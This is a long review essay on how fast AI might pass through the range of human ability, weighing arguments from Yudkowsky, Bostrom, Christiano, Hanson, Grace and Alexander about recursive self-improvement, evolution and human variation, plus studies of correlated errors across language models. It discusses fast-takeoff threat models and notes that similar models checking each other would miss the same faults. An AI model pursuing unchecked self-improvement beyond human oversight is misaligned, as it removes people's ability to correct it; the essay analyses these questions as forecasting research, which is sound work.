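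*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. The rate is substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture, and it is also higher for more accurate models. The paper suggests that models' errors are converging as the models improve. It also acknowledges that some wrong options may be nearly right and attract any model that understands most of the question, in which case models might make the same errors without having similar minds.

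A later study, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), corrects for wrong answers that attract every model, which could otherwise make a particular pair look unusually similar. It takes five answers from each model to each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For each pair of models, it counts how many of the 25 combinations of their answers to a question show both making the same mistake. It then compares this with how often the remaining models choose matching wrong answers to that question.

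*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, language models from three different companies, on 568 questions about future events. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical between human forecasters. Some models may have seen the answers to some questions in training, but the average was 0.78 on the 414 questions that passed a check for this.

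At a correlation of 0.77, averaging the three models' forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, assuming their errors are equally large. At a correlation of 0.2, the reduction would be 53%. Consulting a second and third model therefore helps much less than consulting more people.

The contrast with humans would be more convincing if people had answered the same questions. Forecasters' errors are measured against the same outcomes, which can make the errors correlate even if the forecasters don't share habits of thought. For example, if two people know nothing and answer 50% to every question, their errors (forecast minus outcome) will be identical, and so perfectly correlated. The mix of questions can therefore raise or lower the correlation. Even so, a gap this large is some evidence for Pope's suggestion that humans vary more than the AIs they build.

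### Resembling each other and resembling people

None of these comparisons between models shows that the models are like humans. Researchers would have to compare models with people to find that out. A thousand copies of a very strange program would give the same answers and make the same mistakes, but still have nothing in common with us.

Huh and colleagues review some evidence of this kind. Networks that recognise images develop representations that partly match recordings from the visual areas of brains, and some networks judge the similarity of pictures much as humans do, without being trained to. This is probably because brains and machines both have to extract structure from images. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets out a further test for language. If greater scale and ability push models towards a correct representation of reality, and human brains also have such a representation,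 then larger and more capable models should match recordings of brain activity more closely.

A match with the brain's visual system would not put AI especially close to humans, though. Many mammals have similar early visual areas, with cells that respond to edges at particular angles, so an AI that matched us only in detecting edges would match a mouse about equally well. The systems that use this information to plan and act differ greatly between species. *Convergence Without Understanding* draws this comparison and suggests that language models likewise perceive text similarly but differ in how they use it.

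Another objection is philosophical. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), similar internal structure isn't enough to show that two systems represent the same thing. Suppose an internal state becomes active for horses and for cows seen on a dark night. It might represent horses and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent anything that looks roughly like a horse. Two systems could share this state but differ in what it represents, and only the way each uses it would reveal the difference. This matters little for crossing times, since researchers can measure performance on a task without settling what a system's states mean.

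### What a small region would imply about the transition

If models resemble each other, the time one developer's system takes to cross the human range on a task is a reasonable guide to how long its rivals' systems will take. Systems will probably fail at the same tasks, so the last stretches of the human range would slow every developer at about the same time. Similarity would also make the transition harder to supervise. If two models check each other's work and each misses 10% of faults, only 1% will escape both when the misses are independent, but 10% will when the models always miss the same faults.

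If models resemble people, their abilities should come in roughly human combinations. Someone who can argue a legal case can normally also follow a conversation and plan a week's work. An AI with a similar profile would reach human level in these tasks at around the same time, and a single figure for the time it takes to cross from human-level to superhuman would describe it fairly well. If Karpathy is right about uneven abilities, the dates could be many years apart. In both cases, the profile determines when the crossings happen relative to each other, but not how long each one takes.

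A small region could make the passage from human-level to superhuman AI faster or slower. Developers who know roughly where the good designs are will waste less effort on bad ones, but they may have fewer improvements left to find. Cannell relies on the second effect when he argues that a sudden software improvement of several orders of magnitude is unlikely. He thinks evolution and human researchers have already explored the possibilities so thoroughly that any dramatically better design must be rare and hard to find. That thoroughness is a separate assumption, since a small region could still contain an excellent design that nobody has tried.

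Even similar designs can perform very differently. Cannell describes the human brain as an ordinary primate brain with about ten times as much training, because of its larger size, a longer childhood and some minor adjustments. That was enough for language, which let people accumulate knowledge over generations. He believes such a transition can happen only once, and that AI won't repeat it. A commenter on his follow-up replied that his case against a sudden leap by AI would seem to rule out the human leap over other animals as well. Cannell's answer depends on what was special about language, and the similarity of human and chimp brains doesn't support it.

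Cannell bases the rest of his case against a very fast takeoff on computing power. He defines a very fast takeoff as AI going from the ability of a single human to that of human civilisation in days or hours. In 2023 he estimated that training a human-level AI would need between 10^24 and 10^26 calculations, and that all the high-end AI chips in the world, fewer than a million, could together do about 10^26 a day. He assumed that each level of ability would take ten times as much computing as the one before. On the high estimate, an AI using all those chips could not quite rise one level in a week. On the low estimate, it might rise three. Ten times as many chips would allow about one more level in the same week, whether the minds people can build fill a small region or a large one.

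## The view that AI will pass through the human range quickly

Cannell was arguing against people who expect AI to shoot past human ability within days. A common argument for a fast passage starts from how alike people are:

1. All human brains have nearly the same design.
2. So only small differences in design separate the weakest human minds from the best.
3. AI becomes more capable when developers improve its design.
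4. Small improvements in design take little time.
5. So an AI that reaches the bottom of the human range will soon pass the top.

Even if human brains are alike and the gap between the weakest and the best is small, AI will cross that gap quickly only if small improvements take little time. People who give the argument usually leave this assumption out, so the conclusion seems to follow from anatomy alone. But the assumption is often false. For example, a programmer can spend a month looking for a bug and then fix it by changing one character.

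The argument that AI improves through its design also depends on AI improving by roughly the changes that would turn a weak human mind into a strong one. If developers build something very unlike a brain, as the map diagram allows, they may have no way of making those changes. So the less AI resembles a brain, the less we can learn about its progress from how similar humans are to each other.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom, the best-known defenders of a fast passage, give reasons to expect it besides that likeness, mainly that AI will help to improve itself and that evolution got from apes to humans quickly.

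### Yudkowsky's weeks or hours

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the subject online with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky predicted that at some point a single AI would rapidly become far smarter than anything else around, and would soon produce technology that would take humans decades to develop. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of both men's predictions, quotes him defining "fast" as "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

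That definition doesn't specify how capable the AI would be when the rapid rise began. It might be less capable than the village idiot, or it might already have spent years at human level. The weeks or hours he gives are therefore the length of a takeoff, which may differ from the time AI takes to cross the human range.

Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gave a much wider range, writing that the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence "might be months or years, or days or seconds". He thought some AI designs might need centuries but would hardly matter, because developers would keep trying other designs until a faster one overtook them. This is reasonable if a faster design exists and developers can find it.

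He describes self-improvement with a number, k, from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For AI, it is the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible. Suppose an AI gains 10 points and k is 0.9. That gain leads to another 9 points, then 8.1, and so on, and the total never passes 100. If k is 1.1, each round brings a larger gain than the last, and the growth continues until something lowers k.

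The speed of growth depends on how long each round takes as well as on k. In the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. Yudkowsky notes that with the same k and no late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that had to wait for new chip factories would face a similar delay, but he expects AI to avoid this by rewriting its own software and using existing computers.

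Experiments could also cause delays. Yudkowsky grants that astronomers who thought twice as fast might still be held up waiting for telescope time. But he argues that because most laboratories close at night, researchers must limit progress more than equipment does in most fields. This is decent evidence about laboratories run by people, but if thinking became a thousand times faster, equipment would become the limit in many of them. Yudkowsky allows that this could slow an AI down.

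He thinks AI won't stall at human level because nobody knows of a cause that would make minds suddenly harder to build just beyond that point. This is a good argument against expecting a sudden jump in difficulty there. But improvements could also get steadily harder all the way up, and then AI would cross the human range slowly.

Other writers have defended similar timescales. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala reviews research on human experts and finds no reason to think that AI would need any particular minimum time to become superhuman. He concludes that AI could plausibly become a dominant force within days or weeks. However, the lack of a known minimum is equally compatible with a transition that takes decades. His evidence also includes a possible source of delay. People become expert where they get quick and clear feedback,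 as weather forecasters do, but often fail to become expert without it, as with intelligence analysts. An AI that depended on the same feedback would have to wait for it. More recently, Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* defends a scenario in which a small team's AI goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom makes the case more systematically in the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). He redraws the scale diagram with the village idiot and Einstein almost touching, and concludes that building a machine as smart as the village idiot will almost certainly take longer than improving that machine until it is much smarter than any human.

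He measures a takeoff from the arrival of human-level general machine intelligence to the arrival of radical superintelligence. Katja Grace of AI Impacts summarises and criticises the chapter in *Superintelligence 6*, a post for a reading group on the book. In Bostrom's terms, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. To judge which is likely, he uses a formula:

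rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each improvement takes. Bostrom expects optimisation power to grow sharply once the AI passes what he calls the crossover, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself.

Suppose that human-level AI scores 100 on some scale and superintelligence begins at 1,000. Each point takes 10 units of effort, and developers supply 200 units a year, so the AI gains 20 points a year and needs 45 years to reach 1,000. Now suppose that the AI also works on its own improvement and supplies 2 units of effort a year for every point it has. At 100 points it contributes as much as the developers do, and after that it contributes more. It then reaches 1,000 in only 8.5 years.

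Recalcitrance matters just as much. If each point gets easier or harder in step with the AI's score, the same assumptions about effort give very different results:

| Effort per point between 100 and 1,000 | Developers alone | Developers and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 10 to 1 | 11.5 years | 3 years |
| Stays at 10 | 45 years | 8.5 years |
| Rises from 10 to 100 | 248 years | 36 years |

If improvements become harder to make, the takeoff is slow in Bostrom's sense, even though the AI does most of the work. None of the six cases gives a fast takeoff. Shortening the quickest takeoff from three years to three days would require 365 times as much effort, or improvements that are 365 times as easy.

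Bostrom's redrawn scale supports a quick crossing only if recalcitrance stays low within the human range, because even a narrow range takes long to cross when each point needs much more effort. He gives several reasons it might stay low. A project could buy much more hardware, finding a single missing insight could make everything else work, or an AI could read the whole internet and quickly learn most of what people know. He also expects human-level AI to attract more interest and money, which would add to the effort. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he doesn't exclude a slow one.

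Grace doubts the argument. She thinks its most controversial step is the claim that progress before the crossover will either already be explosive or soon bring the AI to the crossover. Her example is a version of Google's search engine that finds things 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, the faster engine saves them 0.05% of that working time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. A tool has to take over a large part of its makers' work before this kind of feedback makes much difference.

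She also looked for evidence that extra money speeds up research. Funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, but the measures of technical progress she found showed surprisingly little response. This is only one technology, but it suggests that money spent may be a poor measure of effective effort.

A commenter under *Superintelligence 6* questioned Bostrom's example of reading the internet, asking why a human-level AI that could read very fast wouldn't have already read most of the internet on its way to that level. This was a good objection, because developers trained language models on much of the public web while the models were still far below people at most tasks.

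### Putting dates on the scale

The scale diagram is partly about how progress looks to us. People who think of the village idiot as the bottom of the scale will see AI as stuck there for decades. Yudkowsky suggests a scale that runs from a rock through a bacterium, a spider, a lizard, a mouse and a chimp to a human. On this scale, the AI of 2013 was moving along steadily, and an AI that kept up the same pace might seem to appear from nowhere when it reached human level. Bostrom similarly warns that we may overestimate recalcitrance if we see all subhuman systems as merely "stupid". These points explain why fast progress might surprise us, but they don't show that progress will be fast.

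Writers for a wider audience also described how fast this would happen. In *The AI Revolution* (2015), an essay on his blog *Wait But Why*, Tim Urban plotted intelligence against time. He predicted that people would find AI cute when it reached the level of the village idiot, then see it pass Einstein almost at once, because all humans lie within such a small range. In one of his scenarios, AI takes decades to understand the world as well as a four-year-old. An hour later it produces a theory that unifies physics, and after another 90 minutes it is 170,000 times as intelligent as a human.

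Nearly all of the speed in that scenario comes from Urban's assumption that AI improves itself faster and faster, rather than from the narrowness of the human range. An AI that could improve so much in 90 minutes would cross the human range within hours even if the range were a thousand times as wide.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave a similar example in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. In his example, AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimp in 2030. For all we know, he wrote, it could then reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level on 2 January.

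If AI moves along the line at a constant speed, and takes ten years to get from mouse to chimp but one day to get from the average person to Einstein, the first gap must be about 3,650 times as long as the second. If the mouse and the chimp were ten centimetres apart, the average person and Einstein would be closer together than the width of a human hair. The diagram gives no reason to choose such an extreme ratio. With a ratio of 20 to 1, going from the average person to Einstein would take six months, so anyone who expects it to take a day needs a reason to think AI will speed up.

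Alexander's earlier *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) relies on acceleration more openly. It uses an imaginary IQ scale on which rats score 10, chimps 30, the village idiot 60, the average human 100 and Einstein 200. At a steady two points a year, AI would take 70 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein. In the moderate takeoff in *What is superintelligence?* (2016), a repost of the FAQ, AI reaches the level of a chimp in 2035, the village idiot in 2050, the average human in 2054 and Einstein in 2055.

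On this scale, the human range is 140 points wide, nearly three times the distance from rat to village idiot. AI still crosses it in five years, because its gains rise from 2 points a year to 10 and then 100. So someone who rejects the scale diagram and thinks people differ enormously can still expect AI to cross the range quickly. By 2017 Alexander doubted both the diagram and the timetable, after learning how slowly machines had improved at chess.

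### From chimp to human

Unlike the diagrams, evolution provides some evidence about speed. The ancestors of humans and chimps separated roughly six or seven million years ago, which is little more than 1% of the time since most major groups of animals appeared. Human brains are now about four times the size of chimp brains and have mostly the same parts, yet humans can do far more, such as landing on the Moon. If natural selection, which can't plan, produced such a large gain in ability from a small change, developers who build an AI about as intelligent as a chimp may be close to building one as intelligent as a human, and a few more steps might take them far beyond that.

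This argument places chimps close to humans, while the scale diagram places them far apart. Both could be right if the argument is about design and the diagram is about performance, but Yudkowsky originally justified the diagram's spacing by brain design. The argument also makes it harder to claim that the human range is narrow. If a modest change in design made such a difference between species, smaller changes could make a large difference between people, and AI might have a long way to go from the level of the weakest people to that of the best.

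Yudkowsky cites the growth of brains in hominids (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimps) as evidence that extra thinking remained useful. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favor saving the energy, and the brain would shrink. But hominid brains grew as they became more efficient, so the extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used.

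This shows that returns to intelligence didn't collapse during human evolution, but Yudkowsky says we can infer very little from it about how large those returns were. Brain size alone doesn't seem to be enough, since some people have brains 25% larger than others and none of them is superintelligent. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between chimps and humans came from better organisation inside the brain.

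He also argues that evolution should have slowed down if each improvement had been much harder than the last. On his rough dates, evolution took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early hominid with a brain not much larger than a chimp's, to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to reach modern humans. He sees no sign that the later stretch took ten times as long for a similar gain. He admits that this is hard to quantify, since nobody can say exactly how much intelligence increased in each stretch.

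Another difficulty is that years are a poor measure of how much optimisation evolution did. Once hominids competed mainly through intelligence, natural selection may have acted on their brains far more strongly than before. The human brain could therefore have taken much more optimisation to produce than the short period suggests.

Yudkowsky accepts this, but argues that there is a limit to how hard the later improvements can have been. A mutation that raises fitness (the expected number of surviving offspring) by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N) ÷ s generations, where N is the population size and ln is the natural logarithm. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to about 0.6%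 and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If the benefit of each new mutation had dropped steeply, evolution would have produced few further improvements.

However, the formula measures the benefit in offspring, and a small gain in intelligence can bring a large gain in offspring. For example, if everyone tried to mate with whoever seemed slightly cleverer than the rest, tiny improvements would spread quickly. Yudkowsky acknowledges that such competition may have exaggerated the returns. An AI trying to solve a scientific problem would not get this extra benefit from being slightly better.

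Evolution's record might also mislead us because intelligent observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved. They will find every step needed for intelligence in their past, even if some were incredibly unlikely. Yudkowsky replies with a result from the theory of observer selection. If several steps were each very unlikely in the time available, then on planets where they all happened, they would tend to be spaced about equally through the planet's history. The few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans are too short to fit that pattern, so he thinks evolving from one to the other was probably about as easy as it looks.

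The step to human intelligence might be hard for engineers even if it was easy for evolution. But Yudkowsky would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach the level of modern humans. He argues that anyone who can build a *Homo erectus* has already built nearly all the parts of a human brain, and he compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake that chimps already have.

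But he concedes that he could be wrong, because engineers might match *Homo erectus* by methods unlike its brain, and those methods might not extend to the other things humans do. Chess programs already beat people with methods of this kind. The evolutionary argument therefore supports a fast crossing most strongly for AI built like a brain. For any other AI, it rests on the same unstated assumption as the argument from human likeness, that machines will improve by the same changes that improved us.

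### What evolution selected for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a gradual takeoff and defines takeoff by economic growth, gave an influential reply in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argues that chimps are bad at technology mainly because evolution wasn't selecting them for it. If evolution had been selecting for technological ability all along, the leap from chimp to human would suggest that a somewhat larger brain with a few adjustments can transform what a mind can do. But evolution selected chimps for other tasks, so simple changes that would have made them better at science or technology could go unused for millions of years. At the tasks chimps did evolve for, humans are better by a much smaller margin.

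Christiano thinks AI progress should have fewer sudden jumps than evolution's, because AI developers try to make useful systems at every stage and will pick up the easy gains as they go. In this respect, evolution is like a company that makes delivery vans. Nobody designed the vans for speed, so a few simple changes could probably make them much faster. AI developers are more like a racing team that has already made those changes to its cars.

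One answer is that evolution always selects for successful reproduction, and intelligence has let humans reproduce on an enormous scale. If such a valuable improvement took evolution so long to produce, developers might overlook one too. Christiano responds that natural selection can't favor a trait because it will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that benefits the whole group. Developers can plan for distant benefits and get paid for useful inventions.

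Defenders of a sudden jump can still reply that developers aim at what they can measure, so they might spend years improving scores on games or text prediction without noticing an easy route to some broader ability. Christiano's argument makes a repeat of the chimp-to-human leap less likely, but how much less depends on how well developers' targets match the abilities that matter.

### The part played by culture

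Hanson objects that human power comes largely from culture, the knowledge and tools that people learn from each other and add to over generations. Someone who grew up alone would invent very little, however good their brain. On this view, the changes that separated us from other apes mattered mostly because they let knowledge accumulate, so a single AI with a better design would struggle to outdo a whole civilisation.

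*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improved many technologies over decades and each invention made others possible. Hanson still expects a lot of change. According to Yudkowsky, he has predicted a world economy that doubles in a month to a year, compared with more than twenty years today.

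The earlier history of brains gives Hanson some support. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, criticises Bostrom for treating a small increase in brain size and complexity as the cause of humanity's huge gain in power. A much larger increase came before humans and had no such effect. If brains grew for hundreds of millions of years without producing anything like technology, humanity's gain may have come from crossing a threshold, the one-time transition to accumulated knowledge that Cannell describes.

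Yudkowsky takes the culture argument seriously and sets out several rounds of replies. In the first, a critic points out that chimps probably wouldn't understand linear algebra in a million years, even if they could transfer skills directly between their brains, so culture needs individuals who are clever enough to use it. Yudkowsky also suggests that humans may be only just clever enough. Thousands of copies of Einstein that could share their thoughts directly would accumulate knowledge far better than we do with speech and writing.

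He offers a good reply on Hanson's behalf, which is that going from no accumulation to a little might bring most of the benefit, so going from a little to nearly perfect would add much less. He then asks why, in that case, the printing press seems to have done more for civilisation than speech or writing. He remains extremely sceptical that all the big thresholds are behind us, particularly because humans can't rewrite their own minds or expand them onto new hardware.

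The printing press is weak evidence for a fast transition. Its effects are hard to separate from those of other factors, such as trade and new scientific methods, and about three centuries passed between Gutenberg's press and the Industrial Revolution. Better ways of sharing knowledge may take a long time to have large effects. Copies of an AI could share new knowledge with each other in seconds, which would remove much of that delay. But they would still have to discover what people don't already know, and some discoveries would depend on experiments that take months or years.

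## The view that the human range is wide

Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* that on the tasks we care about, people's abilities span a range that is large compared with everything below it, although their brains are extremely similar. People who argue for a fast passage usually assume instead that the human range is narrow. Grace also argues that we can infer very little from the spread in human abilities about how fast AI will improve.

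### How much people differ

On most tasks, human performance goes down to zero, since someone in a coma fails at almost everything. Grace's impression is that people fill the whole range between that and world-champion level. This makes the human range wide in a rather trivial sense, because nothing can do worse than fail completely. Grace is more interested in the distance between ordinary people and the best.

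One of her examples is the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for university students. In one year, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The entrants were presumably better at mathematics than most people, so ability should vary even more across the whole population. But a score of zero only means the questions were too hard for that student, and an easier exam would have shown a smaller gap between the same people.

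Grace also cites the physicist William Shockley, who studied how much the staff of research laboratories published. She reports that he found at least a tenfold difference between the top researchers and the least productive. But according to the summary of Shockley (1957), *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, some individuals produced science at least fifty times as fast as others. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, reports that in a typical case more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years. Including them would make the ratio of best to worst infinite.

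Shockley noted that people differ much less in how fast they run a mile or speak than in how much they publish. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, an ecologist's account of his paper, describes one explanation he considered. To publish, a researcher has to clear eight hurdles, such as thinking of a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, and making the changes a journal wants. If output is proportional to the product of the eight chances of success, someone 50% better at every hurdle publishes about 26 times as much (1.5 to the eighth power), and someone 63% better at each publishes about 50 times as much.

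So people whose abilities differ modestly can differ enormously in what they produce. Commenters suggested another explanation, that early success attracts money and collaborators, which bring more success. In either case, researchers' minds differ less than their paper counts suggest. Under the hurdle model, an AI that improved only moderately at all eight steps at once could cross a fifty-fold range in output. But if it stayed near zero at one step, it would publish almost nothing, however good it was at the other seven.

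Grace's remaining example from working life is the claim that programmers differ tenfold in productivity, which she notes is disputed. It goes back to a 1968 study by Sackman, Erikson and Grant. Steve McConnell, who defends the figure in Construx's *Origins of 10X*, concedes that the study mixed people working in low-level and high-level languages, but says the best were still more than ten times as good as the worst after allowing for such flaws. According to a post in Communications of the ACM, there is little reason to believe the claim. In groups of four or five developers from the 1968 study who did the same task in the same environment, the slowest took on average about four times as long as the fastest.

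Much of this dispute comes from comparing different pairs of programmers. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) points out that comparing the best with the worst always exaggerates the difference, and that a larger sample will usually contain more extreme people. It calculates a ratio of 2.55 between the programmers at the 75th and 25th percentiles, and 3.7 between the 90th percentile and the median. It concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones. The best performers matter for crossing times because AI has to beat them, but one very weak programmer shouldn't determine where the range begins.

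Human bodies share a design too, but Grace argues that they still vary widely. She says the fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. Adult heights commonly differ by a factor of 1.5, and by about four at the extremes. She takes this as weak evidence that we should expect thinking ability to vary widely too.

Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from similar numbers in a comment on *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a discussion that the user DragonGod started in 2023 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Branwen cited 1935 work by the psychologist David Wechsler on abilities that have a natural unit. The best of a thousand people are surprisingly often only two or three times as good as the worst. Branwen considers this range narrow because the full scale might run from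 viruses to superintelligences spanning a galaxy.

Grace and Branwen can both be right. If the worst person scores 1 and the best scores 3, the human range takes up two thirds of the distance from zero to the best human, which is wide in Grace's sense. The same range is also a tiny part of a scale that runs to a million. Grace compares the range with what lies below it, and says she doesn't address how far intelligence could extend above us.

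### What harmful mutations explain

Even if the human range is wide, AI might cross it quickly if improvements are easy to make. Grace argues that the differences between people show almost nothing about how easy improvements are, because people would differ whether improvements were easy or hard.

Every child is born with some new mutations. A mutation that affects the brain is more likely to damage it than to improve it, just as a random change to a machine usually makes it worse. People with harmful mutations have slightly fewer children on average, so natural selection gradually removes these mutations, but new ones appear in every generation. The two processes eventually balance, so everyone carries some harmful mutations. Some people have more of them, or worse ones, so people differ in ability.

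Suppose each child gets one new mutation that harms the brain, and each such mutation reduces the number of children a person can expect by 1%. In a simple model, the average person ends up carrying 100 of these mutations, because at that level selection removes them as fast as they arise. By chance, some people will have about 80 and others about 120. If each mutation lowers a test score by one point, those people will be about 40 points apart. This gap doesn't depend on how hard it would be to design a better brain. It would be the same if an easy change could double everyone's score, or if no improvement were possible.

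This weakens the inference from similar brains to fast progress, since a strong mind may differ from a weak one only in having fewer broken parts, as the fast rocket cars in AI Impacts' parable differ from the slow ones. A reader asked whether computers might quickly become better versions of the same design. Grace replied that the best AI at any time is the best its developers can build, so if they had put a lot of effort into it, it would be strange for them to have a good design but only broken versions of it. This seems right in general, though programmers occasionally find a bug that has been holding back a whole system.

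Her extreme case is a dead brain, which can look very much like a live one. AI passed the level of a dead human long ago, but that didn't mean it was about to pass a live one. The reader who had asked about better versions also objected that a dead brain has no electrical activity, so the two differ in the most important way. Grace agreed, but said her point was that a similar structure isn't enough for similar intelligence. Intelligent and unintelligent brains must also differ in important ways that we can't see by comparing their anatomy.

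By the same argument, Grace's side can't use the wide variation among people to show that AI will need a long time to get from the village idiot to Einstein, because we would expect that variation whether brains were easy or hard to improve. If wide variation were 90% likely in both cases, observing it wouldn't change the odds between them.

All of this assumes that harmful mutations could cause much of the variation on their own. Grace adds that the conclusion would change if the damage from a single mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly better mind. She thinks other findings would be more informative. If human intelligence were rising quickly because of new features in the brain's architecture, such features would probably be fairly easy to discover. If people became much smarter by using more energy to think, larger AI systems might also gain a lot.

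In the 2023 discussion, AI researcher Beren Millidge used mutations to explain why AI might stay in the human range for a long time. He thinks a human brain without damage from mutations would perform very well by the standards of current AI. Because mutations are much more likely to do damage than to bring improvement, people's abilities range from zero up to that peak, and the median person is well below it. A gradually improving AI would therefore have a wide range of human ability to pass through.

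In *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025), Millidge wrote that he was very confused about where talents come from. If some people's neurons are less efficient or less well connected, they should be worse at nearly everything. But someone can be brilliant in many fields and bad at mathematics. Test scores in different subjects do correlate strongly, which is consistent with mutations causing general damage. Mutations may therefore explain part of the spread in ability without explaining specific talents.

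### Alexander's attempts to reconcile the two views

Grace's evidence that chess programs progressed slowly made Scott Alexander doubt the scale diagram, but he thought mutations did not solve the main puzzle. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he asks whether the gap between a mouse and an average person isn't still immeasurably greater than the gap between that person and Einstein. If it is, AI should have taken far longer to reach the human range than to cross it.

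One of his theories is that brains are poorly suited to tasks like chess. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it only runs Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of blocks, and it is extremely slow even though the computer is fast. Perhaps a weak chess player's brain is similar, able to track a flying ball in milliseconds but forced to work out chess moves in a very clumsy way. A master may have found a way to use more of the brain's power. The worst players would then play almost as badly as possible, and the human range would be wide for chess but narrow for things we evolved to do.

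A participant in the 2023 discussion similarly suspected that people differ more at specifically human activities, such as programming or writing fiction, than at those we share with animals, such as finding a way through a maze. Alexander gave driving as a counterexample. It depends on recognising objects and moving among them, which brains evolved to do, but in 2017 he had the impression that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best. However, driving at motorway speed isn't much like anything our ancestors did. Alexander also considered that a machine might average out to human level by being far better than us at some parts of a task and far worse at others.

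His last theory is that humans are so far beyond other animals that the differences among us are also huge in comparison. He suggests a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is still much smarter than a chimp, which fits common sense, but 150 of the 180 points between chimp and Einstein lie within the human range. If AI took five years to reach 20 points and continued at the same speed, it would need another 45 years to reach Einstein's score, more than 37 of them within the human range.

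These scores are invented, so Alexander looked for real data to compare. In a sample of 46 European-American men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. Chimp brains range from 275 to 500. The largest and smallest human brains differ by 450 cubic centimetres, while the smallest human brain is 550 to 775 larger than a chimp's. Alexander describes the two gaps as about the same. The gap among humans is somewhat smaller, but it is far larger than you would expect from the scale diagram.

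He calls brain size a very weak proxy for intelligence. He thinks it probably understates how much people differ in intelligence, because most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient without making it smaller. It could also overstate the difference, since people with large brains are only slightly more intelligent on average, and the man with the smallest brain in the sample needn't have been anything like a village idiot.

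Another measure, the encephalization quotient, adjusts brain size for body size. Mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. Alexander couldn't decide how to read these numbers. The chimp's score is five times the mouse's, and the human's is only three times the chimp's, but the difference between human and chimp is two and a half times the difference between chimp and mouse. The diagram has the same problem of scale, and better brain measurements wouldn't solve it.

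Alexander compares brains to bodies to show that the theory isn't absurd. Two kinds of blue whale differ in size by more than a bacterium and an elephant do. Once evolution had found a way to make very large animals, even minor variation among them was enormous compared with smaller organisms. Similarly, humans might be so much more intelligent than other animals that even minor variation among people is enormous by those animals' standards.

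He draws two opposite lessons for AI. At a steady pace, AI would take a long time to cross such a wide range in common sense or scientific planning. But if evolution raised humans so far above chimps so quickly, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists, just as adding more hydrogen makes a bigger hydrogen bomb. The theory implies a wider range but also gives a reason to expect faster progress, so on its own it doesn't favour a slow crossing over a fast one.

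### Ability to learn and ability to perform

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, thought that both sides had confused two abilities. In *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019), he follows the researcher Eric Drexler in distinguishing competence, or how well someone does a task now, from the ability to learn it. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would beat Barnett easily, but Carlsen has played for hours a day since he was five and Barnett has hardly played. A fair comparison would use people who had practised equally.

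Barnett thinks people differ much less in learning than in competence. We follow lectures at roughly the same speed, and those who try to speed-read remember less. A bolder version of the claim is that most people could learn anything the top humans can if they really tried, whereas a mouse could never learn chess. Like Grace, he explains the remaining differences by comparing brains to machines with broken parts. If one breaks a random part in each of a hundred identical machines, some will stop, some will slow down and some will carry on as before. Every brain has some broken parts, so people vary, but he expects that people with none would learn at very similar rates.

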